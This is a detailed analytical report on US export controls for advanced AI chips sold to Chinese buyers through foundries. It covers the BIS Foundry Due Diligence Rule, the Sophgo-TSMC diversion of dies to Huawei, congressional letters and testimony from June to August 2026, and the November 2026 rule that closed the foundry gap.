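Party loyalty probably explains some of this. House members had split similarly over the H200 rule in January, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200*. Democrats criticized the rule, while Republicans tended to support it as long as BIS vetted the buyers properly. But Moolenaar did not always defend the administration. In December he had asked Commerce for a briefing on the H200 decision and warned that such sales could undercut an advantage Trump had won in his first term (Roy,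 2025, *Nvidia H200 Chip Decision Subject of House China Panel Inquiry*).

Feith testified on June 11 that the guidance had made clear that sales to Chinese subsidiaries could not continue, but he also urged Congress to find out what had shipped, who had received it and what BIS had told the companies involved.

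## The Banks and Kim letter of June 8 on chips made to order

A week after his statement with Warren, Kim joined Banks in writing to Kessler about AI chips that foundries make to customers' designs. Nellis (2026), in *US lawmakers urge tighter rules on contract chipmakers*, reported that the two senators asked BIS to directly address custom chip orders from Chinese firms' overseas subsidiaries. They warned that leaving this gap open "would substantially undermine every other restriction" on China's access to advanced computing. BIS and TSMC did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

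The demand in the June 8 letter was specific enough to tell whether BIS had met it, unlike the June 1 call for "comprehensive guidance". The May 31 guidance did not mention foundries, so BIS had not yet met the demand.

The letter's focus on subsidiaries is a little odd, because the guidance already requires TSMC to get a license before it ships an advanced AI chip to Tencent's Malaysian subsidiary, whoever designed the chip. McGuire, whose warning Nellis cited as background, was worried instead about front companies placing orders for Chinese firms. The letter is much more useful if the senators had front companies in mind too.

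### Ordering a chip instead of buying one

Nvidia designed, tested and advertised the H100. It knows the chip is in category 3A090.a, so when it sells one, it mainly has to find out who the buyer is.

A foundry has less information. It prints many copies of a customer's design, called dies, onto a disc of silicon called a wafer. Somebody then has to cut the dies out, test them and put them into packages with electrical connections, often several to a package. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures for Front-End Fabricators* explains the regulatory terms: the "front-end fabricator" creates the circuits on the wafer, and an "OSAT" (outsourced semiconductor assembly and test) company packages and tests the dies. A foundry can do both jobs, but a customer may prefer to take the bare dies elsewhere.

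So the foundry has to find out what it is making as well as who wants it. A company like TSMC often can't learn what it is making just by looking at the design. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, explains that the foundry's contract may forbid it to analyze the customer's confidential files, and that working out a chip's performance from its design file is hard anyway. The rule adds that if another company does the packaging, the foundry may never learn how many dies go into the finished product.

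TSMC has made a similar point about itself, telling investors that its place in the supply chain "inherently limits its visibility" into who ends up using its chips, according to Bloomberg Law's *TSMC Warns of Limits of Ability to Keep Its AI Chips* (2025). TSMC was under investigation and had an obvious reason to say this, but its statement is consistent with what BIS wrote three months earlier.

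### What a headquarters test can miss

A subsidiary's parent is easy to look up, but a Chinese company could set up a Malaysian chip designer and hide its ownership behind nominee shareholders. The headquarters-based license requirement would still apply, but TSMC wouldn't know it. Kessler later testified that a manufacturer supplying advanced AI chips to a Chinese front company would violate US controls, according to Warren's July letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee. That is legally correct, and TSMC could be liable even for an honest mistake. But the threat of a penalty helps only if TSMC can discover the mistake before it ships the chips.

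The headquarters test is weaker still if the Malaysian designer is Malaysian-owned and has agreed to order chips for someone in China. However carefully TSMC read the corporate records, it would find no Chinese parent, so the test would not stop the first sale. Sending the chips on to China would still need a license, and TSMC would be in legal trouble if it knew about the plan.

BIS can respond by trying to identify more front companies, or by requiring foundries to treat unfamiliar customers' chips as controlled until someone trustworthy vouches for them. In January 2025 it mainly chose the second approach because of the Sophgo case.

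### How Sophgo got dies for Huawei

Sophgo is a Chinese chip designer with a business of its own. The Standard's *US plans to blacklist company that ordered TSMC chip* reports that state-run universities and police stations in China had bought AI chips from Sophgo and Bitmain. An order from Sophgo for a large AI-related chip would therefore not have looked absurd.

In 2023 and 2024, TSMC made roughly $500 million worth of wafers for Sophgo, according to an August letter from Moolenaar published by the House Select Committee on China (2026). Sophgo ordered them as if for its own products, then diverted them to Huawei, which has been under a strict US export ban since 2020. The dies ended up in Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C AI processors. Moolenaar took the $500 million figure from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Lennart Heim, then at the RAND Corporation, estimated that TSMC had made nearly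 three million chips matching the Sophgo design, according to heise online's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei*. Both figures are outside estimates, and Heim's is for chips made, which could be more than Huawei received.

The Canadian firm TechInsights exposed the scheme when it took apart an Ascend 910B in October 2024 and found a TSMC die inside. TSMC matched the die to Sophgo's design and then stopped shipping to Sophgo. In its 2024 annual report, TSMC wrote more cautiously that a customer's chip "might have been diverted" to a restricted entity. The company maintains that it has not supplied Huawei since 2020.

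Even a perfectly enforced headquarters rule would not have helped much in the Sophgo case. Sophgo, often called a front company, did hide the real buyer, but its Chinese headquarters was easy to identify, and advanced AI chips already needed a license for China. TSMC could ship the dies because it did not treat them as advanced AI chips, and it apparently did not know they were for Huawei.

A known Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia could try the same thing, and it would not need to hide its parent if it could persuade TSMC that its chip was too weak to be controlled. So the Banks and Kim letter's concern with subsidiaries is less redundant than it first looks, provided that BIS was not making foundries check what the chips were.

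### The investigation of TSMC

In April 2025, two people familiar with the investigation said TSMC could have to pay $1 billion or more to settle it, according to The Star's *TSMC could face US$1bil or more fine from US probe, sources say* (2025). One source said the regulations allow a penalty of up to twice the value of an unlawful transaction, Taiwan News reported. SemiAnalysis's figure for those wafers is $500 million, so the reported penalty would be about the maximum.

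That would be severe by BIS's standards. In 2023 Seagate, an American maker of hard drives, agreed to pay $300 million, or about 27% of the value of the goods, for shipping more than $1.1 billion in drives to Huawei, according to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025). At the same rate, TSMC would pay around $135 million.

The case was apparently still unresolved in August 2026, when Moolenaar wrote that TSMC faced a "potential" $1 billion penalty and had cut ties with other customers over similar concerns. Kessler, who received both Moolenaar's letter and the senators', said at his nomination hearing in February 2025 that the reports of TSMC chips reaching Huawei were "a huge concern."

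### What BIS required of foundries in January 2025

Under BIS's existing Red Flag 19, a foundry was supposed to investigate before shipping a chip that had more than 50 billion transistors and used high-bandwidth memory (fast memory stacked close to the processor). But BIS found that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could also exceed the performance limits of 3A090. A customer could order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and report whatever performance figures it liked.

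Starting January 31, 2025, the Foundry Due Diligence Rule required foundries and packaging companies to presume that certain logic chips, which process data rather than store it, were in category 3A090.a and meant for data centers. The presumption covered any logic chip that was made with a 16/14-nanometer or more advanced process, or that had a non-planar transistor, a three-dimensional structure common in advanced chips. (Process names like "7-nanometer" are generation labels, with smaller numbers for newer generations.) No one else had to make this presumption, and it did not apply to finished servers.

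BIS provided three ways to overcome it:

- An approved or authorized designer provides a data sheet or other statement showing that the chip's total processing performance and performance density are below the 3A090.a limits.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company on BIS's approved list does the packaging and makes the same attestation.

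For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit was due to rise from 30 billion in 2026 to 35 billion for shipments in 2027 and 40 billion for shipments in 2029 or later. The January text does not mention 2028, apparently because of an oversight by BIS.

BIS listed 33 "approved" designers by name, including Nvidia, Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek, and 24 approved packaging companies, including TSMC, Samsung and Intel.

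"Authorized" was a looser status for designers that BIS had not vetted. Until April 13, 2026, a designer qualified if it was headquartered in Taiwan or a partner country in Country Group A:1 or A:5, neither it nor its ultimate parent was in Macau or a D:5 country, and it agreed to give the foundry information to pass on to BIS. After that date, it also had to apply for the approved list, and its authorized status would end 180 days after it applied. On this original timetable, the stricter terms would have been in force for eight weeks when Banks and Kim wrote.

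Foundries had to send BIS quarterly reports on chips they made for authorized designers if the chips fell under 3A090.a or the foundries had to presume they did. Each report included a questionnaire about the designer, with questions on whether it lacked a website, whether its phone number and address were from different countries, whether any company in its corporate family was headquartered in China, and whether it was paying too much. An unresolved "yes" was a red flag.

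A careful front company could answer these questions without much difficulty, especially before April 2026. Until then, a front company in Taiwan with a decent website and well-hidden owners might have qualified as authorized, and its own data sheet would then have counted. The rule was much stricter for a front company in Malaysia.

### Counting transistors

BIS based the packaging tests on transistor counts because the foundry can work them out without relying on the customer's description of the chip. For a package with several dies, the calculation is:

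total transistor count = sum over the dies of (transistor density × die area)

The density is the number of transistors the manufacturing process can fit in a square millimeter, and the area is in square millimeters. Only dies made with a 16/14-nanometer or more advanced process, or with non-planar transistors, count toward the total. The result is approximate and usually too high, because a real design rarely fills every square millimeter.

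A transistor count is a crude measure of computing performance. A large networking chip could have 35 billion transistors and be of little use for AI. CSIS warned that the rule affected many non-AI chips, because a foundry might be unable to ship them if no one on the relevant list could vouch for them. BIS expected a modest burden of 375 more license applications a year, because companies in Taiwan and the partner countries account for the vast majority of foundries' revenue.

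### An order from Malaysia

Suppose an unknown designer in Malaysia asks TSMC to make a 300-square-millimeter die with a 7-nanometer process that fits 90 million transistors into each square millimeter. The designer says the die is for video processing and sends a data sheet with a low performance figure.

TSMC has to presume that the die is an advanced AI chip because 7 nanometers is more advanced than 16/14 nanometers. The designer is not on the approved list, and it can't be authorized because Malaysia is not in Country Group A:1 or A:5. So its data sheet can't overcome the presumption, even if it is accurate.

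TSMC then has to ask who will package the chip. If TSMC packages it in Taiwan with one die per package, the total is 90 million × 300, or 27 billion transistors. TSMC can attest that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors and ship it without a license. If the designer wants two dies in each package, the total is 54 billion and the presumption still applies.

The designer might instead ask for bare dies, saying that a packaging company in Penang will put each one in its own package. If the Penang company is not on BIS's list, its promise isn't enough. The company could put two dies in each package and make the 54-billion-transistor chip that TSMC would have needed a license to ship. BIS described this trick in the rule, where a customer orders dies just below the limit and has somebody else combine them.

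If the presumption stands, TSMC has to follow the license requirements for category 3A090.a. In January 2025, those rules required a license for any destination, including a transfer to a packaging company within Taiwan. BIS had also created a license exception for chips still being manufactured, but for 3A090.a chips it covered only those from approved or authorized designers.

The table shows how much depends on that worldwide requirement. Its last column assumes that BIS still applies the presumption but enforces the license requirement only for Chinese-headquartered buyers, as it confirmed on May 31, 2026.

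| What the customer orders | BIS enforces the worldwide requirement | BIS enforces it only for Chinese-headquartered buyers |
|---|---|---|
| One die per package, with TSMC doing the packaging | No license | No license |
| Two dies per package, with TSMC doing the packaging | License | No license in practice |
| Bare dies for an unlisted packaging company | License | No license in practice |
| Bare dies for a known Chinese subsidiary | License | License |
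| Bare dies for a front company with a hidden Chinese parent | License | License, but TSMC does not know it needs one |

The bottom row shows the foundry gap. Under the worldwide requirement, TSMC needs a license for any unknown designer whose chip it can't clear, so it doesn't have to discover the hidden parent. Without that requirement, TSMC again has to guess who owns its customer.

The known subsidiary needs a license in both columns. This suggests that BIS had already dealt with the case Nellis describes, provided the presumption was still in force, but BIS had not said whether it was.

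### Whether the license requirement lapsed for foundries

In her July letter, Warren set out the legal argument more fully than McGuire had in the posts Reuters quoted. She wrote that the Foundry Due Diligence Rule makes foundries presume that a chip is controlled, but "does not itself require export licenses". The rule relied on the worldwide license requirement in section 742.6, which came from the AI Diffusion Rule. When BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, the presumption no longer had any consequence for customers outside China who did not appear to be Chinese-owned.

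The text gives her considerable support. A foundry that cannot overcome the presumption must comply with "all license requirements applicable to items specified in 3A090.a". Those requirements are in section 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A), the same paragraph that was at issue with finished chips.

BIS's reasoning in the May 31 guidance also makes the foundry gap harder to dismiss. It depended on the requirement for Chinese-headquartered buyers being older than the Diffusion Rule, and no such older requirement existed for unknown designers in Malaysia. Before January 2025, TSMC needed no license to ship an advanced AI chip to a designer with no Chinese parent. The requirement that would have applied to the front company was therefore new, and by BIS's reasoning it looks like one of those BIS had suspended.

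The reply is that it was new in the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, which BIS published separately on January 16, 2025, a day after the Diffusion Rule. Kessler's reported instruction was not to enforce the Diffusion Rule. The House Select Committee on China's *AI Chipmaker End User Restrictions Undermined by Loopholes* blurs this distinction by saying the headquarters and foundry restrictions were rolled into the Diffusion Rule in 2024.

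BIS also wrote in the introduction to the foundry rule that it "imposes a broader license requirement" on foundries and packaging companies, which is hard to reconcile with Warren's claim that it imposes none. The rule also rewrote the license requirements in the 3A090 entry of the control list, but the worldwide line applied to the "entire entry, except 3A090.a", which read literally leaves out the very chips the rule was about. BIS issued a correction in February that described the entry's license requirement as "added in the January 16 IFR", meaning the foundry rule. Still, the January entry referred readers to section 742.6 for the details, so this is better evidence of what BIS thought it was doing than of a requirement that could stand on its own.

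The compliance dates also support the reply. Foundries had to follow their rule from January 31, 2025, while companies had until May 15 to comply with most of the Diffusion Rule. If the foundry rule depended entirely on the Diffusion Rule for its license requirement, TSMC would have had to presume for three and a half months that the Malaysian designer's chip was controlled, yet could have shipped it without a license. BIS is unlikely to have wanted that. But the early date would have served a purpose even on Warren's reading, because the presumption would have caught orders from openly Chinese companies like Sophgo, which the 2023 license requirements already covered.

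BIS probably never meant to suspend the foundry requirement, which remained in the regulations throughout. But a foundry that stopped applying for licenses after May 2025 would have had a better excuse than a server maker that sold H100s to Alibaba's Malaysian subsidiary, because the server maker had to ignore a restriction older than the Diffusion Rule. The foundry could point to a paragraph that BIS was openly not enforcing for customers without a Chinese parent, and BIS had gone a year without saying that foundries were different.

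### Whether any foundry used the gap

Moolenaar wrote in August that, to his committee's knowledge, foundries including TSMC had followed the rule since it took effect. He wanted BIS to confirm that the rule was still in force, so he had no reason to play down the risk. But he cited no evidence for the claim, and a congressional committee probably would not know about every order.

It is plausible, at least for TSMC. The company faced a possible billion-dollar penalty for dies it had made for one dishonest customer, so it would have been reckless to start shipping to unknown designers based on a clever reading of section 742.6. BIS says only a few foundries can make chips in category 3A090.a, so caution by a few companies would have been enough to keep most such orders from going through unchecked.

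Warren's letter quotes a June Politico report by Hawkins that the gap "may be allowing an unknown number" of high-end chips to reach Beijing, but neither Warren nor Moolenaar named a shipment that had gone through it. This makes the senators' June 8 warning look somewhat overstated. They wrote that controls offered "no meaningful protection" if a buyer could get around them through foundry orders, but a Chinese company still could not get Nvidia's chips from a foundry. It would have needed a competitive design of its own, as Huawei had.

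The gap could matter a great deal for Huawei. In two years, one cooperative customer had brought it millions of dies from a foundry that was no longer allowed to supply it. A rule was meant to prevent a repeat, but BIS had left its license requirement in doubt, and foundries were apparently following the rule by choice. BIS could better tell than the senators whether they were, since the rule still required foundries to send it quarterly reports on their authorized customers.

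## How Commerce and Congress followed up from June to August

On June 17, nine days after Banks and Kim asked Kessler to deal with custom chip orders, BIS published more guidance, but on a different subject. Its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) contains a single question, about whether the May 31 guidance covered only the .a chips and computers or also the related .z items. BIS replied that it covered both, and that the second paragraph of the original guidance listed both.

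The answer is useful to a company that sells, for example, encryption equipment containing an H100, but not to a foundry. The equipment seller might have hoped that a different category number put its product outside the guidance.

BIS also did not change its May 31 reasoning. Hogan Lovells read that reasoning to mean that the non-enforcement policy still applied to buyers without a parent company in a D:5 country or Macau. A Malaysian chip designer with a well-hidden Chinese owner looks like one of those buyers to TSMC.

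### The file name and the dropped guidance

BIS first posted the June 17 document as "fdd-faqs-06.17.26". FDD usually stands for the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. An archived copy shows that the document still had that name on June 20. BIS later changed it to "May-31-FAQ" without notice or explanation, according to Warren's July letter to Kessler, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026).

The original name may mean very little. An employee could have reused an old file or thought of all chip guidance as "due diligence". But it is also the name one would expect if BIS had drafted answers about foundries and removed them before posting.

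On June 23 Politico published an article by Ari Hawkins (not Bloomberg's Mackenzie Hawkins, who had covered the dispute within the administration) headlined "Commerce nixed tighter China guidance for chipmakers". The article makes the second explanation more likely. But the article and the file name may not be independent evidence, since the file name was already public and could have prompted the reporting. Warren cited the article in her letter but did not say who had dropped the guidance or why.

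If Commerce did write foundry guidance and then drop it, its silence was by then deliberate. BIS may have preferred to wait for a full rule. Its lawyers may have noticed that the May 31 argument, which relied on a requirement older than the AI Diffusion Rule, would not work for a foundry's unknown customers. Or the administration may have wanted to avoid a quarrel with Beijing. Reuters had reported in June that Commerce was holding off on blacklisting the AI company DeepSeek and more than 100 other firms for that reason, as Shepardson and Freifeld later recalled. Nothing public connects that decision to the foundry guidance.

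### Kessler's testimony of July 14

Kessler next faced questions in public on July 14, at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing on BIS's budget. He did not mention foundries in his prepared testimony, *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026). But Representative Young Kim, a California Republican (not Senator Andy Kim), asked about loopholes that might let Chinese companies get American-designed AI chips through "overseas foundry subsidiaries", according to the Office of Rep. Young Kim (2026).

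That wording is a little muddled, because the foundry gap concerns chips that the customer designs, and the possible subsidiary is the customer, not the foundry. Still, Representative Kim chairs the subcommittee on East Asia and the Pacific, and her question shows that the concern had reached House Republicans by the hearing, just over five weeks after the letter from Senators Banks and Kim.

Kessler testified that a manufacturer would violate US controls by supplying advanced AI chips to a Chinese front company. But TSMC still needed to know whether it had to get a license for a customer whose parent company it could not identify. According to Warren, Kessler failed to confirm that BIS was enforcing the requirement to get a license in such cases.

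BIS had promised in May 2025 to replace the Diffusion Rule, but Kessler told the committee that he did not want to because the rule was not "worth replacing", Shepardson and Freifeld reported. He added that there would be "future regulatory action in the area of chips and AI". The foundry rule relied on a license requirement from the Diffusion Rule, so it needed either that requirement or a new one. Kessler did not rule out a new one, but he gave no date for it.

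Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, was angrier about the finished-chip gap and asked why the May 31 guidance let Chinese companies keep Blackwell chips they might have obtained through smuggling or loopholes. Kessler replied that companies without a license should disclose the violation themselves. "That is just a frickin' circle that you talk in," Huizenga said.

Huizenga somewhat overstated the concession, which BIS limited to "bona fide" data center operators who otherwise follow the regulations. A company that knowingly bought smuggled chips would have trouble qualifying. Kessler's reply still did not answer him, because self-disclosure might reduce a company's penalty but does not settle whether a Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia may keep running the chips.

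### More money for enforcement

The hearing was meant to be about money. The administration wanted $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027, an increase of $215 million, according to the political news service Legis1. That would nearly double the agency's budget. Most of the increase was for enforcement:

| | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
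| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials stationed abroad | 25 | 65 |

Kessler testified that his officials had more cases and leads than they could handle. He also defended their record, saying that BIS's penalties had risen from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. The recent cases he listed included a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, and a $95 million penalty for Cadence, which makes chip design software. He did not list TSMC, whose case over the Sophgo dies was apparently still open.

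The budget request predates the senators' June push. Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reports that Lutnick defended it before a House subcommittee on April 23, more than a month before the May 31 guidance. He argued that new agents would pay for themselves through fines.

The money also would not close the foundry gap. More officers could help BIS uncover front companies, particularly with 40 more of them abroad. But if BIS is not enforcing the license requirement for customers who appear to have no Chinese parent, officers must prove who the parent is before they have a violation to pursue. By then, the foundry may have shipped the chips.

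BIS was also doing little to publicize the suspicious companies it already knew about. At the hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's top Democrat, complained that BIS had added no Chinese companies to the Entity List since October. The list names foreign firms that American suppliers need a license to sell to. Kessler replied that enforcing the existing list was important. It is, but a foundry cannot use the list to screen out a front company that BIS has not put on it.

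### Warren's request for records

Warren's letter to Kessler is dated July 17, but the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026) gives July 23, the day she announced it, as the day she sent it. Her deadline was August 7, so BIS had either 21 or 15 days, depending on when she sent it.

Unlike the June 1 statement, the letter relied on a legal right to information. A ranking member normally cannot subpoena an agency without help from the majority. But the enforcement section of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) requires any information "obtained at any time" under the export regulations to go to a congressional committee "of appropriate jurisdiction" if its chairman or ranking minority member requests it. Warren's committee clearly qualifies, because the next section of the law names it as one of two committees that the president must notify before amending the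 export regulations.

Warren requested six categories of records, nearly all from after BIS announced its non-enforcement policy on May 13, 2025. How well the law supports her depends on whether BIS "obtained" the information or produced it:

| What Warren requested | What it could show | Information BIS "obtained"? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Letters and opinions to companies on whether they needed a license to ship advanced AI chips to Chinese-owned buyers | Whether BIS had approved sales that it later called illegal | Arguably |
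| 2. Letters and opinions to foundries and packaging companies on whether they needed a license | Whether BIS had privately given the answer it would not give publicly | Arguably |
| 3. License applications, decisions and conditions under the foundry rule | Whether foundries were still applying | Yes, at least the applications |
| 4. Letters and opinions to any company on whether the foundry rule's license requirements remained in effect | Whether BIS had taken a position on the foundry gap | Arguably |
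| 5. Foundries' quarterly reports and their vetting forms for authorized designers | Which less-vetted designers were ordering advanced chips | Yes |
| 6. Every version of the June 17 document, and any assessment of how non-enforcement affected the foundry rule | Whether BIS had seen the gap and chosen to say nothing | Probably not |

The first category would test the anonymous paper's allegation that BIS had told a company in writing that it needed no license. BIS could object that it wrote such an opinion rather than obtaining it. Warren could reasonably reply that the confidentiality rules in the same section list advisory opinion requests "and the response thereto" among the information "submitted or obtained" in running the export control system. That suggests that BIS's replies count too, although Congress did not repeat the list in the provision Warren invoked.

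The sixth category is the most interesting and the hardest to get. It covers BIS's own drafts of a question-and-answer document and its internal views on how the non-enforcement policy affected the foundry rule. The law bars BIS from using this section's confidentiality rules to withhold information from Congress, but that does not give Warren a right to the drafts.

ECRA also sets no deadline, so she chose August 7 herself. It lets a court enforce the Commerce Department's subpoenas but includes no similar procedure for a senator whose request the department ignores.

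She also could not freely publish what she received. A member may not disclose information that a company submitted in confidence unless the full committee decides that withholding it is contrary to the national interest. TSMC's reports on its customers would almost certainly be confidential, so although a Democrat could obtain them alone, she would need Republican votes to release them.

On July 29 Warren sent Lutnick and Kessler a second, broader letter, asking for answers by August 12 (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She mentioned the foundry gap only in a quotation from Politico and asked nothing further about it. Her questions were about BIS's loss of staff, the nearly frozen Entity List and slow licensing. BIS took an average of 62 days to process an application in 2025, up from 38 in 2023. Warren wrote that BIS had added nothing to the Entity List since October 9, 2025, but also asked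 why there had been "only" four additions in 2026, apparently referring to four notices in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

The backlog makes a worldwide license requirement more burdensome for foundries. A legitimate Malaysian designer could wait two months or more for permission to receive its own chips. But the backlog is a poor reason for BIS to abandon the requirement, because the extra work would be modest. BIS had expected the foundry rule to produce 375 more applications a year, just over 1% of the 30,500 it processed in 2025.

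### What happened to an earlier request

Warren had used the same power in December 2025, when she and Meeks requested H200 license applications under ECRA, according to the Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks' *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power Under Statute* (2025). They set a deadline of January 12 and also asked for the evidence behind any approval and a briefing from Kessler before he approved any H200 license.

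Commerce seems to have answered at least part of this. Kessler testified at the July hearing that the department had given Congress a confidential list of H200 applications and their status, Shepardson and Freifeld reported. He did not elaborate, so it is unclear when Commerce sent the list, which members received it and whether it was a response to the December letter. A list is also less than Warren and Meeks requested, since it need not include the evidence behind BIS's decisions.

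The July request has no known public answer. This is limited evidence that it went unanswered, because most of a proper answer would be confidential and Kessler mentioned the H200 list only in passing. In November, Warren and Coons asked Commerce, the State Department and the White House to preserve their records on AI chip export controls, including licensing decisions, in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). The letter doesn't show whether the July request was answered, because it followed new reporting about Nvidia and a suspected Chinese intelligence operation, and a senator might ask an agency to preserve records even if it had already shared some of them.

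BIS had given Congress slow or partial replies before. Michael McCaul (2023), then the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, listed several from the Biden years. In November 2020 the committee had asked for licensing data on all Chinese companies on the Entity List. Six months later it received data on two, Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, and nothing after that. BIS had not responded to a March 2021 request for its licensing decisions on SMIC. Given that record, Warren's three-week deadline was optimistic, and missing it would not by itself show that BIS was hiding something about foundries.

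### Moolenaar's letter of August 6

The day before Warren's deadline, Moolenaar wrote to Kessler about the same problem in a much warmer tone. In the letter, published by the House Select Committee on China, he thanked Kessler for the May 31 guidance, called the decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule "an important action", and welcomed the plan to hire more enforcement officers. He then asked BIS to confirm that the Foundry Due Diligence Rule was still in effect.

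Despite their difference in tone, Moolenaar and Warren both trace the problem to the foundry rule's dependence on a license requirement that first appeared in the Diffusion Rule, and both cite Huawei's use of Sophgo as an example of what could happen. But Warren wrote that BIS had "inadvertently stripped" the foundry rule of its license requirement, while Moolenaar saw an ambiguity created by BIS and a risk that foundries would conclude the requirement was gone. His office was less careful when it released the letter on August 10 under a House Select Committee on China headline about restrictions "undermined by loopholes".

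Moolenaar was careful not to endorse the reading that BIS had stopped requiring a license, because he worried that companies would use it "as cover against any future enforcement actions". If a foundry had shipped dies to an unvetted customer, its lawyers would want to make that argument. Warren had already made it publicly, and she had reason to be blunter, since she wanted BIS to admit its mistake.

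He proposed two ways to remove the doubt. BIS could issue short guidance, like that of May 31, stating that the worldwide license requirement still applied to exports from foundries. He thought this would change little in practice because many companies in the industry already seemed to read the rules that way. Or BIS could issue a single rule that formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule and created a separate worldwide requirement for foundries and packaging companies. The new requirement would go in section 744.23, where the headquarters-based requirement had been until January 2025.

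The first option is faster, and BIS could have taken it in June. But BIS would need a better explanation than the one it gave on May 31, probably that it had issued the foundry rule separately and had never suspended it. Moolenaar's wording would also limit the guidance to foundries, although packaging companies have to make the same presumption about advanced chips. They would still have to infer that the guidance applied to their own exports.

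The second option is more reliable, because foundries would no longer depend on a paragraph that BIS enforces for some buyers and ignores for others. It also avoids the gap in the regulations that BIS would have created by deleting the Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement without replacing it, since the foundry rule relied on that text. However, the second option takes longer. In November BIS chose a version of it in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule and narrowed the ways some designers' chips could escape the foundry presumption.

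Moolenaar asked for a staff briefing by August 31 on BIS's plans for clarifying the foundry rule and on any investigations into chips diverted because a foundry had not followed it. He did not invoke ECRA or request documents. His second request is narrower than Warren's six categories, which mostly covered what BIS had told companies and what the companies had filed, but it gets closer to the more important question of whether BIS had found any diverted chips.

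### The evidence that would decide between them

Warren and Moolenaar could both be right. BIS may have stopped requiring foundry licenses in May 2025, as Warren argued, while TSMC and the few other companies able to make these chips kept acting as if licenses were still required, as Moolenaar believed. The two claims need to be checked against different records.

BIS's letters to foundries would be the best evidence on the license requirement. If BIS told TSMC in writing after May 2025 that it still needed a license for unvetted customers, the requirement was ambiguous mainly to outsiders, and Warren's account of an open gap would be much weaker. If BIS told a foundry that it did not need a license, Warren would be right, and Moolenaar's term "ambiguity" would understate the problem. If BIS told foundries nothing, "ambiguity" would be the best description. The internal assessments in Warren's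 sixth category could then show whether BIS had recognized the problem.

It is harder to establish whether chips got through, even with everything Warren requested. The quarterly reports cover chips made for "authorized" designers, so a foundry that stopped seeking licenses for a designer who was neither approved nor authorized would not have to list that designer's chips in them. In the license files, a steady flow of applications from TSMC would support Moolenaar, but a drop to zero could mean either that TSMC had stopped applying or that it was turning unknown customers away.

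The most useful record would be a list of all the advanced dies each foundry had shipped since May 13, 2025, showing the designer, the packager and the grounds for shipping. BIS could then look for unlicensed shipments that had not cleared any of the foundry rule's checks. Even one would show that a foundry had used the gap or broken the rule. Finding none would strongly support Moolenaar's belief that foundries had complied. ECRA lets BIS require books and records from anyone subject to that law, so it does not have to wait for a foundry to volunteer such a list.

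A teardown like the one that exposed Sophgo could also reveal diversion, but it would be harder to interpret. Huawei received its TSMC dies from orders made in 2023 and 2024, so investigators would first have to show that a newly discovered die was made after May 2025. They would then have to trace how it was diverted. If a front company had passed the foundry rule's checks, the rule itself would have failed. The gap that worried Warren would be the cause only if a foundry had shipped the die without making those checks or getting a license.

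## The export rule of November 2026

Banks and Kim got an answer on custom chips a little over five months after they asked for one, in a 132-page rule that is mostly about renting computing power to Chinese companies. BIS released it in mid-November as an interim final rule, so it took effect right away, on November 19, and the public had 60 days to comment afterward.

The text uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence" or "AI", but the chips are the same. BIS explains in a footnote that it is following an executive order called "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence".

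### Fewer ways to clear a chip

TSMC must still presume that a logic chip made with a 16/14-nanometer or more advanced process is a controlled AI chip. But if the chip's designer has ties to certain countries, a transistor count by TSMC or an approved packaging company no longer overcomes that presumption.

According to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), an article in South Korea's Electronic Times, a designer can no longer rely on the counts if it is located in a country in Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, or in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The same applies if its ultimate parent is headquartered in any of those countries. Such a designer can rely only on approved or authorized status.

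A designer has to pass both parts. Tencent's German subsidiary would fail because of its parent company, and a German company's design unit in Malaysia would fail because of its location.

The senators raised the Tencent case in June. Until November 19, TSMC could package a small die for such a subsidiary and ship it without a license if the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. Now TSMC needs a license even if the chip has nothing to do with AI, unless BIS has approved the designer. The rule largely addresses the senators' letter for subsidiaries whose parent is known.

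### The license requirement behind the presumption

The presumption has no effect unless a license requirement applies to the chip, and the dispute in June was over whether one still applied. BIS has now repealed the worldwide requirement that caused the dispute, along with most of the rest of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on AI model weights. A Swiss bank can now buy an H100 without a license because the regulations allow it, whereas previously it relied on BIS's promise not to enforce them.

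Morrison Foerster points out that BIS kept two parts of the Diffusion Rule, the license exception for chips still being manufactured and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for these chips. That reach keeps a chip made in Taiwan under US jurisdiction wherever it goes next.

BIS replaced the worldwide requirement with the older license requirement for destinations in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. It also added the five countries, which it says present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The headquarters-based license requirement still applies everywhere.

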